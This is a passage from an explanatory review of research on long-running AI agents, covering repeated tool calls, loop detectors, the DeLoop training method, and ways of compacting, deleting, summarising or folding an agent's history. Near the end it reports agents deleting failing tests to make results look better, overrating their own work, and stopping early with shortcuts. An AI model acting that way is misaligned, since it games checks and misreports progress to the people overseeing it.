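A million-token project need not produce a million-token history, though. In most runs, the agent started with only the project's README file and the names of the other files, and had to search for anything else it needed. It used an average of 10 to 22 turns, depending on the model. Once the history filled 40% of the context window, the harness also began to compress files the agent wasn't using. The result therefore suggests that agents can read large projects selectively, but it isn't evidence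 that they handle long histories well.

The comprehension score also doesn't measure whether the agent completed its task. One of its five parts multiplies the share of available tools that the agent used by the share of its calls that ran without error. An agent could score well on this part by trying many tools and still not fix the bug.

Albayaydh and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, that performance deteriorates faster and faster as coding conversations get longer. But the decline is in a separate "efficiency" score, which has a correlation of −0.71 with the number of turns. Half of that score rates the speed and memory use of the code the agent writes, and another quarter drops automatically when the agent edits more files. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become less reliable. Some of the paper's figures are also implausible.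 For example, it estimates that editing more files can lower the score by 0.375 points, although the models' average scores all lie between 0.59 and 0.64.

Albayaydh and colleagues report from the study's logs that agents reread material and repeated failed calls more often after about 12 turns. The longer history may have caused this, or the conversations may have been long because the agents were stuck.

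*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, offers stronger evidence that running out of context window is unlikely to be the main cause of breakdowns in long runs. Agents ran a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, and there was no clear link between when they broke down and when their window filled up. This doesn't rule out context rot, which may have affected Gemini 3 Flash while its window was still mostly empty.

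## Why agents repeat the same tool call

Some of the agents described above got stuck repeating calls they had already made. This is common in small models and some of Google's Gemini models, and it usually becomes more common when the harness compacts the history. Runs with a repeated call also fail more often. But small models rarely solve many more tasks when researchers stop them from repeating calls, so repetition may more often be a sign that an agent is stuck than the reason it fails.

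### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study by Google, Boston University and others, define a loop by comparing each step with every earlier step in the run. If a_t is the tool call at step t and o_t is its result, step t is a loop when

(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) for some earlier step i.

The comparison ignores spacing and the order of a call's arguments, but the results must match exactly. The two steps don't have to be next to each other. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one loop.

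In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, starting from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some useful work, the agent looped, making the same search twice more and getting the same answer because it had never marked the server as visited. It later marked the server, which allowed the search to move on.

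The definition includes the result because repeating a call is often sensible. Suppose an agent starts a training job and checks on it every ten minutes. If the first check returns "queued" and the second "running", the second is not a loop. If the third also returns "running", a detector that compares only text will flag it, even though the check was useful because it told the agent that the job was still going. Some deployed detectors allow for this. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, describes a separate category for repeated status checks, and OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* lets developers exempt tools that repeat harmlessly.

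Exact matching also misses some wasted work, because rerunning a training experiment may give a slightly different number each time and rewording a search makes it a new call. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), Claude searched for the release year of "Desertion" and then searched again with "book film movie" and a list of years added. *CARE-PO* (2026) used a broader test, in which a language model judged whether each call was necessary, and classed 61.0% of a 9-billion-parameter model's calls as removable.

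But a looser definition of a loop would also count useful work. *EmailBench* (2026) found that one version of GPT-5.5 made consecutive calls to the same tool with different arguments in 70.1% of its failed runs, and some of these calls may have fetched the next page of a list. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B kept its full history, near-duplicate calls appeared more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

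### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. They used 300 tasks and gave the agent up to 30 turns for each. In the compacted runs, the harness kept the instructions and the six most recent messages and replaced everything in between with a summary. It did this whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, or 1,400 for the Gemini models, whose runs were shorter.

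| Model | Loop rate with full history (%) | Loop rate with compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

Compaction raised the loop rate for every model except Llama. The Gemini figures include short runs that needed no compaction. On the 139 tasks where the harness did compact Gemini 3.1 Pro's history, the loop rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks with the full history.

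Chen and colleagues investigated why Qwen3-8B repeats tool calls by sampling its next action at 300 points in its compacted runs, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. In a related test, a one-line note of the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the original record.

Yet 25.2% of the compacted runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the model's input. The two findings are compatible, because a small risk at each step adds up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at every step, about 33% of 12-step runs (1 − 0.967^12) would contain a repeat. Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history averaged 12 steps, and 29.0% contained a repeat. The calculation is only an illustration, since the 3.3% applies only to the latest call and the risk rises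 during a run.

The remaining 32.1% of compacted runs repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Compaction therefore didn't make the model more likely to repeat calls it could still see, which it did in 25.2% of compacted runs, compared with 29.0% of runs with the full history. Some repeats of summarised calls may have been attempts to recover lost results, as in LOCA-bench, although Chen and colleagues' detector counts them as loops. Lost results probably don't explain all of these repeats, because the model was instructed to keep its actions and their exact results in the summary, and the loop rate was still 62.7% when Chen and colleagues added an explicit list of past actions.

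Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, isolated the effect of compaction more directly. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. At 590 points where the harness had compacted MiniMax-M3's history, they restored the apps to the same state and ran the agent several times with the recent history intact and several times with the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to be blocked or cause an error, and about 3 points more likely to repeat an earlier call. The gap in repeats widened at the second action. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and found that agents often took extra steps after compaction, apparently to reconstruct what they had lost.

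### Why models copy themselves

Models can loop even when compaction hasn't removed any of their history. One likely reason is that language models are good at continuing patterns. Many contain induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier match to the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat", after which an induction head raises the probability of "sat". *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in ordinary text generation, each repetition of a sentence makes another repetition more likely.

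*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with failed tool calls, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a particular wrong call, then added that call and its error message to the history and measured again. Among four candidate calls, the wrong one's average probability rose from 6% to 54%. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call itself, not from a misunderstanding of the error. A longer error message with a hint about the correct call made no clear difference.

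This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that a record of a call makes the model less likely to repeat it, but the two studies tested different kinds of calls. Gumaan made up the wrong calls, and the models had been unlikely to choose them. Chen and colleagues used calls that Qwen3-8B had chosen itself and would often choose again without a record of them. A record could plausibly make a model more likely to make a call it would rarely choose, and less likely to repeat one it would often choose. Model size may matter too, since Gumaan found a weaker copying effect in the larger models of each family.

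The results of Gumaan's second experiment are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues. When Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting each failed call from the history raised this share to 80%. The model always picked the most likely next token, so the same input produced the same mistake. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error lowered the share to 16%, but the drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks.

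Models also imitate the form of their earlier turns, which Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. As the history grew, models paid more attention to their own earlier replies and about the same attention to input from the user or environment. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across eight simulated environments with its full history and 64.9 with only its six latest turns. But on CodeGym, it solved 31.7% of tasks with the full history and 18.0% when the harness simply cut off older text. A record of an earlier call can warn an agent not to repeat it, but can also give the agent a pattern to copy. The warning is probably more useful in tasks like CodeGym's, where the agent has to keep track of what it has already done.

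Training can also make behaviour more repetitive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards. *RAGEN* (2025) applied this method to agents working over several turns and found that performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In a game about choosing between uncertain rewards, the model's reasoning was varied early in training but later settled into a fixed template, which the paper calls an "Echo Trap". This is only indirect evidence about repeated tool calls, because the finding concerns reasoning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites another explanation, that reasoning models loop because they avoid correct actions that are harder to carry out.

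Sometimes the fault is in the harness, whose code may make the model retry until an answer passes some check, with no limit on attempts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and found 68 failures of this kind. A limit on retries would end these loops regardless of what the model did.

### Whether loops make agents fail

In Chen and colleagues' compacted runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs with a loop and 12% of those without one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. These gaps don't show that loops cause failure, because hard tasks take more steps and so give the agent more chances to repeat itself. An agent may also repeat a call because it is already stuck.

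*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) offers some evidence that loops do harm. With moderate noise added to its observations, an agent working on a mechanical puzzle repeated fewer sequences of actions and succeeded more often. But the noise could also have helped in other ways, such as by making the agent try a wider range of actions.

A better test is to stop the repeats and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues tried many ways of stopping them with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, all with compaction at 4,096 tokens.

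| Remedy | Loop rate (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Block repeated calls | 5.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7 | 23.7 | 14.9 |
| Have the model criticise itself when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Choose tokens more randomly | 63.3 | 29.3 | 17.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for loops | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
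| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with extra pairs from other environments | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Only the pairs from other environments | 55.3 | 31.3 | 15.1 |

Many of these results come from a single run through the 300 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Even so, how often agents loop is clearly only loosely related to how often they succeed. Blocking repeated calls removed nearly all the loops without improving the success rate, and the remedy with the highest success rate removed almost none of them.

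### Blockers, detectors and reminders

Chen and colleagues' blocker stops the agent from rerunning any call it has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate of 5.7% counts only calls that ran. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and used about as many steps, so the blocker saved hardly any of the agent's limited turns. The experiment shows that running the repeated calls did little harm in itself, but it doesn't show whether losing turns to them was harmful.

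A blocker also has to allow or refuse a call before the result is available. In 39.2% of the compacted tasks without a blocker, Qwen3-8B repeated a call at least once and got a new result. A strict blocker would refuse those calls too. This would be a serious problem for an agent waiting for a training job, because the agent would keep getting the old status back.

Stuck detectors avoid some of this by waiting for a pattern. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes one that is on by default in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. It flags an agent when

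- the same action gives the same result at least four times,
- the same action causes an error at least three times,
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without making progress,
- two actions and their results alternate for at least six cycles, or
- the agent keeps running out of context window.

The detector can then stop the run. It would not have flagged the agent that searched three times for the same server. It also compares the thoughts that accompany each action, so an agent that rewords its reasoning may escape detection. Stopping a stuck agent saves money but doesn't finish the task, and in Chen and colleagues' test it slightly lowered the success rate. OpenRouter can instead hand the next turn to a stronger model, then return to the cheaper one. That may be more useful when an agent repeats itself because it can't work out what to do next.

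Reminders seem to work when the agent has nothing left to do. *RADAgent* (2026) uses open models to run the steps of a DNA-sequencing analysis. Its model tended to repeat a tool call when it should have declared a step complete, and a message that forced it to write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In CodeGym, where a stuck agent often still has work to do, reminders and self-criticism barely changed the loop rate.

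On Gumaan's 24 tasks, instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repetition, although success rose from 42% to 58%. Preventing the model from writing any call that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, but success stayed at 42%.

### Training a model on its own loops

Training can change which call the model proposes. The reinforcement learning method in the table subtracts reward for each loop. This cut the loop rate to 15.0% but gave the model no example of what to do instead.

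DeLoop, Chen and colleagues' method, builds preference pairs from runs in which the agent loops but later recovers. Each pair contrasts the repeated call with the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server as visited over searching again. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

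The training method is direct preference optimization. Let x be the history just before the loop, y⁻ the repeated call and y⁺ the later action. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant, here 0.05. At the start, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the original did.

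Training can lower the loss by making the good later action more likely, but it did so almost entirely by making the repeated call less likely. In one run, the average log-probability of the repeated calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the later actions fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. The expression inside σ therefore grew to 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1), or about 4.2, and the loss dropped to 0.014.

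The model learned what to avoid but did not become more likely to choose the action that had worked. Chen and colleagues confirmed this at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped. After training, Qwen3-8B repeated the call at 6.0% of these points, down from 15.6%, but took the recorded recovery action about as often as before. It submitted a final answer at 24.0% of the points, up from 3.6%.

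This could replace loops with premature stopping, since an agent that answers immediately never repeats a call. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent averaged only 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of tasks. The standard version of DeLoop avoided this loss. On the 164 tasks where it averaged four steps or fewer, it solved 30.1% of runs in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model took 13.0 steps to solve the same share. Most of the extra steps on those tasks had evidently been useless, and removing them saved compute without improving the success rate.

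### Why larger models gained more

DeLoop barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate, but raised Qwen3-14B's from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.7% to 44.8%. The simplest explanation is that escaping a loop helps an agent only if it can find a better next step. Qwen3-8B may often have been unable to solve the task even without loops, whereas a more capable model could succeed with the turns it would otherwise waste on them. If so, loops could matter more in strong models, even though strong models seem to loop less.

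Another of Chen and colleagues' results complicates this explanation. Qwen3-14B looped in 9.3% of runs after training on Qwen3-8B's pairs, compared with 12.3% after training on pairs from its own runs. Yet with Qwen3-8B's pairs it solved 44.3% of tasks, no more than before training, so looping less was not enough to help even the larger model solve more tasks. Qwen3-14B may have learned something else from its own pairs, such as when to keep working, or the much larger set of 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B may have made it stop too soon. The result for Qwen3-14B with its own pairs also comes from a single run.

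Part of the gain came from reversing the effect of compaction, which had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 9.0 percentage points. DeLoop restored 7.1 of those points. DeLoop also raised the success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when the model had its full history.

In other environments, agents again looped less but did not succeed much more often. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, trained with the extra pairs, on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions. The loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2%, while accuracy stayed the same. In AppWorld, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

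### Loops in frontier models

Few loop rates have been published for the strongest models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 21.3% with the full history shows that the problem is not limited to small open models. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash made identical calls in 30% to 45% of runs on two sets of questions when it planned one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole sequence of calls in advance. These counts include identical calls that returned different results. The harness can therefore greatly affect how often a model repeats itself.

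Other studies suggest that repetition causes few failures in the best models. *CLI-Universe* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, by its main cause. GPT-5.4 attributed 0% to 7% of leading models' failures to repeated steps, compared with 23% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The leading models failed mostly because they checked their work badly or not at all. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), 8.2% of the cases in which a model failed a task in all three attempts involved a tool error that the agent never got past. Only some of those agents would have been repeating the same call.

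In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests how models use scientific tools, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per problem and answered 23.4% correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and answered 41.3% correctly. Weaker models often called similar tools again without getting new information. None of these studies gives a loop rate for the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in autumn 2026. The SWE-rebench maintainers say that new models don't get stuck in endless loops, which is consistent with the low figures from Terminal-Bench, but a run can include several wasted calls without looping endlessly.

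Chen and colleagues' rates with compaction probably overstate the problem for deployed agents, because a limit of 4,096 tokens is far below what those agents use. Qwen3-Coder-Next adds an estimated 680 tokens per step, so an agent using it would reach that limit after about six steps. RADAgent's harness handled inputs of up to 115,495 tokens and trimmed the history only 24 times in 267 recorded runs. In CodeGym, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 64.7% to 51.0%.

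A larger limit leaves more records in place, but the model has to use them in a much longer history. Chen and colleagues' runs with the full history suggest that a record of a call does less to prevent a repeat over time. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it was 16.5% likely to repeat the call with the full history present, compared with 4.9% just after it had first made the call. This difference may exaggerate the decline because the researchers picked points where the model had repeated itself. The runs also averaged only about 24,000 tokens, so they don't show how often an agent loops at 100,000.

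## Shortening the context: methods, gains and losses

A harness can shorten an agent's history in several ways, and each risks removing something the agent still needs. On search and coding tasks, shortening often cuts costs by half or more and leaves the success rate about the same or somewhat higher. Shortening does the most harm when the agent can't recover what the harness removed. On the CodeGym tasks described earlier, for example, Qwen3-8B did much worse once the harness cut off older text.

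### Seven methods

| Method | What stays in the context | What goes | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old tool results | Instructions, the agent's reasoning and calls, recent results | Older results | Once a result is a set number of steps old |
| Summarising at a limit | Instructions, a summary, often the last few steps | Everything else | When the history reaches a set length |
| Summarising when the agent chooses | Instructions and a summary | Everything else | When the agent judges that part of the work is finished |
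| Notes in files | Whatever the agent reads back | Nothing, unless combined with another method | When the agent writes or opens a note |
| Fresh session with a handover document | Instructions and the document | The whole previous session | Between sessions |
| Sub-agents | The sub-agent's report | The sub-agent's own steps | When the main agent delegates a task |
| Folding | The history before the subtask, plus a short report | The steps of the subtask | When the agent finishes the subtask |

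Notes make the other methods safer because the agent can reread them after the harness removes the original text. Sub-agents and folding are similar, but a sub-agent usually starts with only the instructions the main agent writes for it, while a folding agent starts the subtask with the main history still in its context.

The methods also differ in how well they work with caching. If the harness deletes a tool result from ten steps back, the provider has to recompute the last ten steps. Folding avoids this because it leaves the history before the subtask unchanged.

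Another option is to keep text out of the history in the first place. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference, Anthropic staff described having the model write a program that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the result that matters.

### How a failed experiment and a length rule get lost

Suppose an agent is looking for a faster way to train a small language model and has to write a report on its findings. At step 5 it opens a guidelines file that limits the report to four pages. At step 40 it doubles the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the model. It has switched off warm-up, the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, and the run fails.

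If the harness deletes tool results after ten steps, the guidelines disappear at step 16 and the training log at step 51. The tool calls remain, so the agent still has a record that it opened the guidelines and tried the doubled rate. But it has no record that the run failed unless it commented on the result at the time, and it can't recover the page limit unless it opens the guidelines again.

Suppose the harness summarises the history at step 100 instead. The summary might read, "Doubling the learning rate is unstable. Keep the report short." It leaves out that the failed experiment ran without warm-up, and it omits the exact page limit. If the agent later turns warm-up on, the doubled rate might work, but the agent has no reason to try it. A second summary, written when the agent is busy with something else, might drop the learning-rate result and the length rule altogether. The agent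 could then repeat the failed experiment and write a nine-page report, exceeding the limit.

The page limit was vulnerable because it arrived as a tool result. It would have been safer in the user's original request, which many harnesses keep word for word. Repeated summaries also add to the risk. If each one has a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail survives ten summaries only about 60% of the time. In *Long-running Agents*, a survey of how companies build such systems, Osmani (2026) says that goals get distorted in this way, and that this is the most common reason agents do something nobody asked for.

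Saving the original text lets the agent recover details lost when the context is shortened. The harness in lethain's *Building an internal agent* compacts the history when it passes 80% of the context window and stores the old version as a file that the agent can search. A note such as "learning rate doubled, warm-up off, failed" would take fewer tokens to read. Both help only if the agent looks them up, and the agents in LOCA-bench often skipped lookups they needed.

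A summary can also preserve a mistake. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, retells a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was playing a Pokémon game in which the player has to bring a thirsty guard a drink. The 1996 version requires lemonade and the 2004 remake requires tea. The model became wrongly convinced that it needed tea and spent many hours looking for it. A summary that listed "find the tea" as the current goal would pass on the mistake without the steps that led to it, making the mistake harder to notice.

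### Deleting or summarising

A harness can shorten an agent's context by deleting old material or by summarising it, which keeps at least the gist. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared the two methods on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of the agent it tested. One version of the harness replaced every tool result more than ten steps old with a short placeholder and kept all of the agent's reasoning and calls. The other waited until 31 steps had built up, then summarised the oldest 21 and left the last ten intact. The table shows the share of bugs each version fixed, with the cost per bug in brackets.

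| Model | Full history | Old results deleted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |
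| Average | 33.3% ($0.78) | 33.3% ($0.41) | 32.4% ($0.43) |

On average, deleting old results nearly halved the cost without changing the success rate, while summaries did slightly worse. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so most differences within a row could be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning is the exception. Its success rate fell by 4 points when the harness deleted old results but kept its reasoning, and by 9 points when summaries replaced both. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that shortening the history doesn't significantly reduce success, but both drops were statistically significant in their own tests. Qwen3-32B with reasoning had no drop in success, though its costs barely changed either, probably because its runs were too short for the harness to remove much.

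Summaries also made some agents run longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with deletion. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise prompt an agent to stop. Longer runs might be useful when an agent gives up too easily, but not when it is pursuing an approach that won't work. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

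How many steps back a harness should start deleting depends on what else it keeps. A limit of ten steps worked well in SWE-agent, the harness used for the main tests, but success dropped drastically with the same limit in OpenHands. The researchers had to raise it to 58 steps to match the results they got with summaries. SWE-agent removes failed attempts caused by syntax errors and OpenHands keeps them, so ten steps of OpenHands history may contain much less useful work.

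Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the methods, deleting old results throughout and summarising only after a much longer delay. On 50 bugs, the combination cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It also raised the success rate by 2.6 points, which is little more than one extra bug fixed.

Coding suits deletion well, because an agent can open a file again or rerun a test. An agent can also repeat a web search, and Li and colleagues found much the same thing there. They tested three open models on three sets of search questions, and shortened the history whenever it filled 30% of the context window. The table shows averages calculated from their results across all the models and question sets. The last row is their own method, which lets the agent choose when to summarise.

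| Method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 46.7% | $0.19 |
| Delete everything after the question | 49.3% | $0.05 |
| Keep only the last three turns | 52.1% | $0.07 |
| Summarise at the limit | 51.8% | $0.08 |
| Summarise when the agent chooses | 56.5% | $0.09 |

Keeping the last three turns worked as well as a summary, and erasing all of the agent's progress worked slightly better than keeping all of it. The agent with the full history had to stop when its window was full, while the others could keep searching. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from less context rot and how much from the extra room. Either way, the first part of a long failed search seems to have been of very little use to these agents.

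### Choosing when to summarise

Li and colleagues' method, SelfCompact, scored an average of 4.7 points higher than summarizing at a fixed limit. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to decide whether to compact, using a checklist. The model should compact if it has finished part of the task or is close to an answer, but not if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to quote evidence from its history for each condition. If the model decides against compacting, the harness removes the question and answer from the history.

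The checklist was essential. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any time without a checklist, its average score fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with summaries at a fixed limit (41.5%). Models evidently do not reliably detect when their history has stopped being useful. With the checklist, they usually summarised well before the 30% limit, and they gained the most on the questions that needed the longest searches.

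Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarise its work 12 times on each competition mathematics problem and compared its answers before and after each summary. The answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. If the harness had skipped every summary when the answer was already right, accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness could not do this because it would need to know the right answers.

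SelfCompact's gain in mathematics of up to 18.1 points over no compaction is less convincing, because the models without compaction stopped after 16,000 tokens, while those with SelfCompact used between 29,000 and 93,000. Summaries at fixed intervals are a fairer comparison, because Li and colleagues gave them almost the same number of tokens as SelfCompact. SelfCompact scored higher in 11 of those 12 comparisons, by an average of about 4 points.

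Summarising on a fixed schedule can still be useful if it lets an agent keep searching. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) presents SLIM, a search harness that summarises the history periodically and has separate tools for searching and for opening a page. With OpenAI's o3 model, SLIM scored 56% on BrowseComp, 8 points more than any other open-source harness, and made four to six times fewer tool calls. The separate tools may explain part of this, since an agent that opens only the pages it needs adds less text to its history.

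SLIM's score rose with the agent's search budget, though each increase helped less than the one before. o3 scored 17.0% without tools, 22.0% with a budget of 10, 44.7% with 50, 53.7% with 100 and 56.0% with 150. The last increase raised the average number of tool calls from 47 to 76 for a gain of 2.3 points. According to *Lost in the Maze*, earlier search harnesses often failed because they collected long, noisy text, used up their context window or budget, or stopped early.

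### Folding a finished subtask

Folding summarizes the work one subtask at a time. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two extra tools. `branch` starts a subtask with its own instructions, and `return` ends it with a short message about the outcome. The harness then replaces all the subtask's steps in the history with that message. In one search for a research publication, folding four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000. In the earlier example, the agent would branch to test the doubled learning rate and return one sentence. The condition about warm-up would survive only if the agent included it in that sentence.

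Sun and colleagues tested folding with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and on SWE-bench Verified. They limited each input to about 32,000 tokens and allowed ten branches, so the agent could process about 327,000 tokens in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

| Method | Longest input (tokens) | Search, before | Search, after | Coding, before | Coding, after |
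|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32,000 | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Full history | 327,000 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32,000 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 32,000 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, with extra penalties | 32,000 | – | 62.0 | – | 58.0 |

Before training, the agent did best with its full history, even though this was ten times longer than the folding agent's inputs. Folding and summaries therefore hurt its performance more than context rot did. After both agents had the same training, folding beat the full history in search, but by only four questions out of 150. Adding extra penalties during training widened the lead to twelve. In coding, the best folding agent solved three more problems out of 500 than the agent with the full history, which is no real difference.

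The training used three extra penalties. The first targeted agents' habit of doing long searches in the main history, where nothing would remove them, and applied when that history passed half of its limit. The second targeted their habit of carrying on with the next subtask without returning from the last one, and applied when another model, GPT-5-nano, judged that the agent had strayed from its subtask. The third applied to failed tool calls. After this training, the agent completed 93.5% of its searches within the limit, up from 80.6%, and its main history shrank from about 12,200 tokens to 7,800. Ordinary training without the penalties made both results worse.

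Sun and colleagues also gave the agent up to 50 questions at once. Its advantage over an agent that kept the full history grew with the number of questions. For 50 questions it used an average of 32.6 branches, although it had never needed more than ten in training. This test favours folding, because the questions were unrelated and the agent could safely forget how it had answered each one. In research, however, the details of one experiment often matter for the next.

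### Fresh sessions and models that hurry

Some models hurry to finish as they near the end of their context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and found it so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction was not enough for good results on long tasks. The company therefore ended the session and started a new one with a handover document. This worked better because the new session started without the old context, but it made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and added delays.

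The context itself helps to cause this kind of premature stopping, unlike the cases in LOCA-bench, where agents seemed to misjudge how much was left to read. An agent that hurries through its last experiments could easily look like one with poor judgement. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, preferred a GPT model to Claude Opus for long unsupervised work because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

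A fresh session depends on what the last one left behind. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a first session that sets up the project and later sessions that each advance it. According to Osmani, the first session turns the request into a list of features and writes a script that starts the project. Each later session works on one feature, runs the tests, adds to a progress file and saves its code. Anthropic staff said at the AI Engineer conference that they kept the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it. The instructions also forbid the agent to remove or edit tests, since agents often delete failing tests to make the results look better.

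The simplest version of this design is the Ralph loop, a short script that programmers run around an existing agent. It picks an unfinished task from a list, starts a fresh session with the relevant notes, runs the tests, records what happened and moves on to the next task. Only what is in the files carries over between tasks.

Tests matter here because models rate their own work too highly, and a new session can't query the old one about a claim in its notes. In one of Anthropic's scientific projects, Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days building a Boltzmann solver, a cosmology program that calculates how matter and radiation developed in the early universe. Osmani describes how a plan and a log, both kept in files, carried the work between sessions. A new session could measure the solver's accuracy without relying on the log by comparing its results with those from CLASS, an established program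 for the same calculation. The solver's results came within 1% of those from CLASS. An agent doing open-ended research has no such reference, so a wrong conclusion in the notes can mislead every later session.

Dividing a large project among many agents also keeps each agent's history short, but it creates coordination problems. Cursor first gave all the agents equal roles and had them lock shared files while they worked. The locks caused delays, and the agents avoided difficult changes. Removing the locks fixed the delays, but the agents still avoided difficult changes. Cursor settled on planners that explore the code and hand out tasks, workers that each carry out one task, and judges that decide when a round of work is finished. The workers need to know very little about the rest of the project, but this is possible only if the planner can describe each task completely in advance.

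Sub-agents have also helped slightly with search. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that they improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

### The two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

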